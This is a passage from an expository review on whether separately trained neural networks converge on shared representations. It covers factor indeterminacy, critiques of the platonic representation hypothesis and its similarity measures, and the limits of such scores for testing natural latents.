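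Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, discusses a problem that remains even if the model is known exactly and something has fixed the rotation. Suppose there is one factor, and half of the variance in each test comes from the factor and half from independent noise. The best estimate of the factor from p tests captures a fraction p/(p + 1) of its variance. The rest is a remainder that is uncorrelated with every test. If you reverse the sign of this remainder, you get a different factor that fits the model and the scores equally well. The correlation between the old factor and the new one is

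(p − 1)/(p + 1).

With a single test, the two factors are uncorrelated. With 9 tests their correlation is 0.8, and with 99 it is 0.98. The factor fully explains the correlations between the tests, so it satisfies mediation, but a few tests can't determine its value.

In the long debate among psychologists, some responded that this indeterminacy is ordinary uncertainty, which the posterior already describes. Peeters argues that the posterior only restates the problem and that the solution is to have many observables. He shows that the indeterminacy disappears as their number grows to infinity. Some of it persists when measured in bits, however, because the factor is continuous and a second batch of tests can still provide up to about half a bit of information about it.

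Peeters treats the factor model as a neural network with one hidden layer and connects its indeterminacy to posterior collapse, a failure in variational autoencoders (networks that learn to generate data from hidden variables). When the posterior collapses, it equals the prior, so the data provide no information about the hidden variables. Peeters regards this as a general feature of such models, not just a training fault.

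### Do networks trained separately converge?

Wentworth and Lorell's evidence for convergence includes the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. Huh and colleagues compared image networks and language models on captioned pictures and found that the better language models tended to have representations more similar to those of the image networks.

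Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two flaws in such comparisons. Some measures give wider networks higher scores even for unrelated representations. Deeper networks also have an advantage, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. To correct for both, they repeatedly shuffled the captions and counted only the similarity above what nearly all the shuffled versions produced.

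Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of networks and 1,024 captioned images. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the images with the pattern among all the captions. The correction reduced its correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure compares each image's ten nearest neighbours with its caption's, and its correlation stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that networks converge only on local relationships, meaning which items are close to which.

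In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) disagree that the convergence is only local. They point out that the two measures differ in more than scale, because CKA depends on numerical similarities and the neighbour measure doesn't. To get a global measure that ignores numerical values, they linked all 1,024 items into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, and counted how many of the 1,023 links two networks shared. After the same correction, this overlap also tended to grow with the size of the networks.

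The networks increasingly agree on which items belong together, but they agree much less on how far apart those items are. You et al. gave each shared link or neighbour less weight the more its distance differed between the two networks. When a 1% mismatch cut the weight to about 37%, only about 6% of the original similarity remained, both locally and globally. A stricter test always lowers the score, but the advantage of larger networks also faded.

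Some of the similarity may come from the networks' design rather than from what they learn. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA similarity score of 0.864 for language models with random, untrained weights and only 0.612 for trained ones, so a high score isn't evidence that models learned the same things. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of four language models grouped concepts from the same topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms. This suggests that the models agree largely because the same words occur together in their training data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers also disagree about what the shared object would be.

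### Similarity is not isomorphism

None of these scores measures whether two representations are isomorphic. If a network gives each of the 1,024 images a different embedding, the embedding determines the image, and therefore the embedding in any other such network. All such networks are isomorphic on this set of images, and each stores the same 10 bits. Even a network that placed the images at random would be isomorphic to the others, although it would share only about 1% of its nearest neighbours with them.

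A high score doesn't establish isomorphism either. Two networks can have the same images as neighbours even if one stores small details that the other discards. The scores are more informative about the format of the information, which the theorems don't specify.

The captioned images also provide a partial test for natural latents, with the image as X1 and the caption as X2. If an image network and a language model both computed exactly the same variable, that variable would be redundant, and any latent that mediated between images and captions would have to determine it. A score above the shuffled baseline shows that both networks preserve some of the information that images and captions share. But it doesn't give the redundancy error in bits, and it doesn't test mediation, because images and captions could share much more information than the two networks capture.

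No published experiment seems to measure both errors for a variable inside a trained network, or to look for the same natural latent in two networks trained separately. Wentworth's small experiments on image-recognition networks tested the older idea of information at a distance. Kirchner's test of condensation on GPT-2 is closer to such an experiment, but it scored concepts from one network and didn't compare them with another's.
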